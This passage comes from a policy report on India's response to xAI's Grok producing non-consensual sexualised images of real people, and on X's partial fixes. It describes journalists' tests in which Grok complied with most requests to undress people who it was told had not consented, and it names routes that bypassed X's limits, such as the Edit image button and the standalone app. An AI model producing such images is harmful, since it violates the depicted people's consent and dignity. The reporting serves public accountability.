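It is also unclear whether the items disappeared everywhere. PTI's sources said "blocked", while The Hitavada's *X accepts mistake, removes 600 accounts; assures compliance* (2026) uses both "removed" and "blocked". X can hide a post in one country and leave it visible in others, which would do little to help a woman whose picture was circulating abroad. Storyboard18's sources said X had taken down the "flagged" content. If the government had flagged all 3,500 items, the number reflects how much the government found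 and is weak evidence of how much X found through its own searches.

The officials' account gives concrete information on only one of the subjects the ministry had listed for the Action Taken Report, the action against content, users and accounts. Officials did not describe the Chief Compliance Officer's role or any reports to the police. They also did not say whether X had preserved evidence from the 600 accounts, although deleting accounts could destroy it. They had rejected X's first reply for being vague about safeguards, but their account of its later assurances was just as vague. "Enhanced measures", for example, might mean a change to the model, a filter on prompts or more moderators.

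Officials were willing to call this progress, which fits the measured tone Sinha observed in the government's handling of X. Sinha recalls that in an earlier case, the ministry sent law enforcement officials to deliver notices.

### Obscenity and consent

Deshpande and Anam, lawyers at the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, objected to how the ministry framed the harm. Whether a picture is "obscene" or "vulgar" depends on moral and cultural standards. They argue that the woman in the picture is wronged because somebody made a sexual image of her without her consent, whether or not the image counts as obscene.

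The wording of the notice supports them. Kumar refers repeatedly to obscene, indecent and vulgar content, and to women's dignity and privacy, but never uses the word "consent". A photograph altered to put a woman in a bikini might not be legally obscene, which would give X an argument for leaving it up. The direction against nudity "in any form whatsoever" would cover even a picture that everyone in it had agreed to.

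In the ministry's defence, some of the law it cited depends on consent. Section 66E of the IT Act punishes publishing images of a person's private areas without their consent, and a victim who complains under rule 3(2)(b) does not have to prove obscenity. The ministry's guide for victims is also about non-consensual imagery. But X's staff had to act on the letter itself, and a reader of that letter would conclude that the ministry wanted less indecency on the platform.

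Deshpande and Anam also criticised the ministry for building its response around takedowns and platform enforcement. This is only partly fair, because the ministry had ordered a review of how Grok generates images, and officials found X's reply inadequate largely because it did not address safeguards. The lawyers' stronger point is that the ministry opened no dedicated investigation of Grok as an AI system and relied on X to review its own product and report back. They add that a chatbot not attached to a social network might fall outside the intermediary rules. They want binding duties on developers, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. When Deshpande and Anam wrote on 21 January, nobody had independently verified how many people the images had harmed or whether X's fixes were adequate.

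## X's public announcements, outside tests and later records

Only unnamed officials have described what X promised the ministry. X also made several public announcements about Grok's images in January 2026, and outsiders could test some of those.

### From a warning to a paywall

On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, say that interest in Grok's image editing exploded that day. In their count for The New York Times, the Grok account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December.

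Musk replied on 3 January to a post about "inappropriate images", according to the timeline in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by AI Forensics, a European non-profit that studies algorithms. He warned that "anyone using Grok to make illegal content" would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". X's Safety account repeated the warning that day, US time, and extended it to anyone "using or prompting" Grok. It said X dealt with illegal content by "removing it, permanently suspending accounts" and working with governments and the police where necessary. ThePrint reported that X's Global Government Affairs account issued the same statement on 4 January, Indian time.

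Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) notes that X did not apologise for how Grok worked. The only illegal content X named was child sexual abuse material, so a woman in an altered photograph could not tell whether X's warning covered her case. According to Northeast Now, X also linked to its content rules, which allow consensual adult nudity if users label it and do not display it prominently. The ministry had just told X that Grok must not generate nudity in any form.

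X did not always remove such images when people reported them. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a Bloomberg story, describes a 23-year-old student who found on New Year's Day that two strangers had used Grok to depict her in a bikini and then in dental floss. She and her friends reported the pictures but heard nothing, and the pictures were still online when the story appeared.

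X then limited the Grok account's image tools to paying users. Conger and colleagues date the change to 8 January, and AI Forensics dates it to 9 January. Other users received a reply from Grok that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers", as quoted in The News Minute's *Grok restricts but does not shut AI image generation*. People could still generate images without a subscription in the standalone Grok app, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

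X later said the limit would help it hold abusers accountable. That claim has some merit because a payment is easier to trace than a throwaway account, and the ministry had complained about fake accounts. But subscribers could still generate the same images. AI Forensics found that verified users had made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards, and concluded that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability".

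### The statement of 14 January

X's Safety account announced broader limits late on Wednesday 14 January, US time, three days after officials in Delhi reported that X had accepted its mistake. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes the main passages of the announcement.

X said it had taken "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from altering photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or other revealing clothes. The ban applied worldwide and included paying subscribers, but it covered only the Grok account.

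X also said that, "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", it would geoblock requests for pictures of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothes. Geoblocking means switching off a feature for users in particular countries. The geoblock covered the Grok account and "Grok in X", the chatbot inside the platform. Matthews (2026) pointed out in The Washington Times that the post did not mention any safety measures for the standalone Grok site.

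It is unclear whether India is on X's list. Outlook India's *X Tightens Grok AI Controls To Prevent Obscene Deepfakes* mentions India in its full headline, but its quotations from X name no country. TechSpot reports that the geoblock applies in the United Kingdom, and that X cited a British law against creating non-consensual deepfakes. Users who tried to generate a blocked image saw the message, "Unfortunately I can't generate that kind of image."

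Indian law has no equally direct ban on creating such a picture. Section 67 of the IT Act punishes people who publish or transmit obscene material, and in *Aveek Sarkar v. State of West Bengal* (2014) the Supreme Court held that a nude or semi-nude picture is not obscene in itself. Judges must consider the picture, its context and contemporary community standards. Many pictures of people in bikinis would not be obscene by that test. Parliament wrote section 66E, the privacy offence that depends on consent, for images of a person's real private areas, and it is uncertain how far it covers a body generated by software. Rule 3(2)(b) of the IT Rules requires platforms to remove morphed images after a complaint but does not criminalise creating them.

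X could therefore have read "where it's illegal" as excluding India. The ministry could reply that it had already told X what Grok must not generate in its notice of 2 January. Indian obscenity law has to be applied picture by picture, which a geoblock can't do because it is either on or off for a whole country.

### What outside tests found

On the day of the announcement, Musk asked on X, "Can anyone actually break Grok image moderation?" Several newsrooms and researchers tried.

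The Grok account itself had improved. In a sample of 20,000 images it posted between 25 December and 1 January, AI Forensics found that 53% showed people in minimal attire. By 13–14 January the share was below 10%. Most of that second period came before X's announcement, so the paywall or an earlier, unannounced filter probably caused part of the drop. The share would also fall if fewer people asked for such pictures, so it doesn't measure how often Grok refused. Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that the account had since largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

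Other checks of what people could post on X were less favourable. Singh (2026) reported on 17 January, in *X’s Grok AI Tool Still Generates Sexualized Content Despite Promised Restrictions*, that journalists had still been able to create sexualised content with Grok and post it on the platform. According to a summary in Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*, the Indian technology policy site MediaNama saw the Grok account still undress women in users' photographs for some paying subscribers but not others. Neither report gives the number of prompts used.

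X users could also bypass the Grok account. On 15 January the Associated Press found that free users could still edit pictures with an "Edit image" button on X, and in the standalone app and website (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*). A free account in California produced images of people in bikinis. Matthews reported that the button also worked for The Washington Times that afternoon. These tests show that X's promise was narrower than it sounded. They do not quite show that X broke it, because X had promised to restrict the Grok account and the button was a separate route.

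According to TechSpot, The Verge found in the United Kingdom that it could still use free accounts on X's mobile apps or websites to undress real women in photographs and put them in sexualised poses. This result is harder to excuse because X had said the geoblock applied there.

Reuters ran the most systematic test, described in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters in the United States and the United Kingdom gave the Grok chatbot, not the public account, photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed. They asked for sexualised or humiliating versions and told Grok that the people pictured had not consented. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts, or 82%. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned it that the subject was particularly vulnerable.

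On 27 and 28 January Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts, or 67%. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Reuters could not tell whether X had changed anything. With so few prompts, the drop from the earlier round could be chance. Grok explicitly called a request inappropriate only seven times in the two rounds. In other failed attempts it returned an error, did not respond or drew somebody else.

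The reporters chose extreme prompts, so these percentages do not show how often Grok complied with ordinary users. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every identical or nearly identical request, which suggests that such a filter was technically feasible.

The standalone app and website had the weakest limits. Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at AI Forensics, told Wired that he could upload a photograph to Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator, and have it put the person in a bikini. AI Forensics also analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, some of it involving people who appeared to be minors. A male reporter at The Verge later got Grok to undress him in his own photographs for free in the app, on the website and in X's chat interface, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing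 women without their consent, still undresses men*.

IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that Wired later found such deepfakes still on Grok. However, researchers told Wired that filters introduced since January appeared to have reduced the undressing of real people. Musk has defended a permissive policy for invented people, saying Grok should allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", as R-rated films do.

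None of the tests with a known location was run from India. Reuters' reporters were in the United States and the United Kingdom, the Associated Press used a Californian account, and the summary of MediaNama's check does not give its location. The ban on edits by the Grok account applied worldwide, so a failure elsewhere is some evidence about India too. But a Californian account cannot show whether X has geoblocked a feature in Delhi. Sending the same prompts from Indian and American accounts on the same day could show this.

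### How 3,500 items compare with Grok's output

Deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh analysed the images that the Grok account posted over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January 2026. The Star reports that she identified about 6,700 an hour as sexually suggestive or nudifying. At that rate, Grok would take about 31 minutes to post 3,500 such images, the number of items that officials said X had blocked.

Other estimates support the scale of Oh's count. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to classify 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or about 8,300 an hour. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk has sued, extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images and put the total at just over three million, which included images of men and about 23,000 images of children.

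But the half-hour comparison does not give a removal rate. Oh counted new images from one account, worldwide, on one day. The officials' undated figure covered content blocked after complaints in India, some of which may not have come from Grok. Oh's count may also include images that did not break Indian law.

The available figures don't show how many of Grok's images were of people in India. If one in a hundred of The New York Times' 1.8 million were, there were 18,000 such images, about five times the 3,500 items X blocked. Even if every blocked item was a Grok image, X could have blocked them all only if the share was below about one in five hundred. India is one of X's larger markets, so X probably blocked only a small part of the total.

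### Looking for confirmation in the records

Rule 4(1)(d) of the IT Rules requires large platforms to publish a monthly compliance report listing the complaints they received, the action they took and the number of items they removed through automated monitoring. It remains unclear whether X's reports for December 2025 to March 2026 support the officials' figures. Even a complete set might not be enough to confirm them, because the rule does not require X to separate Grok's images from other posts or to describe new safeguards in a model.

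Some government orders are also secret. In August 2026 a senior IT ministry official said the ministry does not discuss its section 69A blocking orders because they are meant to be confidential, according to The New Indian Express' *X will have to comply with Indian law* (2026). The official was responding to Musk's announcement that X would show users which government had requested a restriction and why. If the ministry used section 69A against any of Grok's images, it would not have published the orders.

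Ministers' answers in Parliament have been general. On 5 August L. Murugan, a junior information and broadcasting minister, told the lower house that platforms must report certain offences to the authorities and lose safe harbour if they fail in their duties. Prokerala's account of the answer mentions neither X nor Grok. It is unclear whether the ministry ever formally closed the matter or penalised X.

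On 3 March 2026, X users in India found that they could no longer open adult posts. They saw the message "Due to local regulations, this content is restricted on X." Deccan Herald's *X platform complies with IT Rules 2021, geo-blocks adult content in India* links the change to the ministry's pressure over Grok. X had issued no formal press release, according to Oneindia's *Has Elon Musk's X Banned 18+ Adult Content in India?*. Kerala Kaumudi's *Social media platform X bans all consensual adult and sexual content* (2026) takes its explanation for the change from Grok, whose answers are poor evidence of the company's reasons.

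The block is consistent with X's promise, reported by officials in January, not to allow obscene imagery. It also hid lawful work by consenting adults, and it does not show what Grok will generate. But it makes it harder for X to argue that Indian law is too uncertain for a geoblock on Grok, because X was now restricting a whole category of sexual content across India.

### The amended rules and the July answer

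An amendment to the IT Rules may also explain the March block. The government notified it on 10 February 2026, and it took effect on 20 February, eleven days before users noticed the block. The news agency ANI reported in *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026) that platforms must now use automated tools or other suitable technical means to stop users from creating, altering or sharing AI-generated material that breaks any law. They must also label lawful AI-generated content and attach traceable metadata to it.

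This weakens X's main argument from January, because suspending users afterwards does not meet a duty to prevent the picture. X can still argue about which measures are "reasonable" and whether a given picture is unlawful. The second argument is now harder to make, because the banned material, as Murugan describes it, includes content that impersonates individuals as well as obscene content. A realistic fake of a real woman in a bikini might therefore be banned whether or not it is obscene.

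The amendment also cut the time a platform has to act on a court order or a valid government intimation from thirty-six hours to three, and on a victim's complaint about an intimate image from twenty-four hours to two. The two-hour deadline could greatly limit how far a picture spreads. But the short deadlines apply to much more than sexual images, and a platform with three hours to decide has good reason to remove content before assessing it properly. The South First (2026) reported that in March, after X had withheld a number of accounts in India, the Internet Freedom Foundation warned that shortened deadlines threatened free expression and satire.

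On 29 July a member of Parliament asked whether chatbots count as intermediaries, and whether the government would distinguish AI systems that help users reach other people's content from those that generate their own. Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, replied that it "depends upon the nature of the service provided, the functions performed" and the applicable law, without adopting the MP's distinction.

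X's safe harbour for users' posts therefore does not automatically extend to pictures that Grok generates. Grok may still be protected, because Prasada left the matter to be decided service by service. The answer also creates a difficulty for the government. The February duties bind intermediaries, so if Grok's standalone app is not one, xAI could argue that the duties do not apply there, though it would then have no safe harbour to rely on. In the tests, the limits were weakest in that app and on the website.

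The ministry's later reported steps were not about Grok. In August an official said the ministry might make its advisories and directions binding on platforms, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). That would give more legal force to advisories like the one of 29 December 2025, which the ministry had cited against X. In September the government questioned whether Meta was acting as an intermediary when it ran advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre questions Meta's 'intermediary' status over Facebook, Instagram ads* (2026). Officials could ask X the same question about Grok's images.
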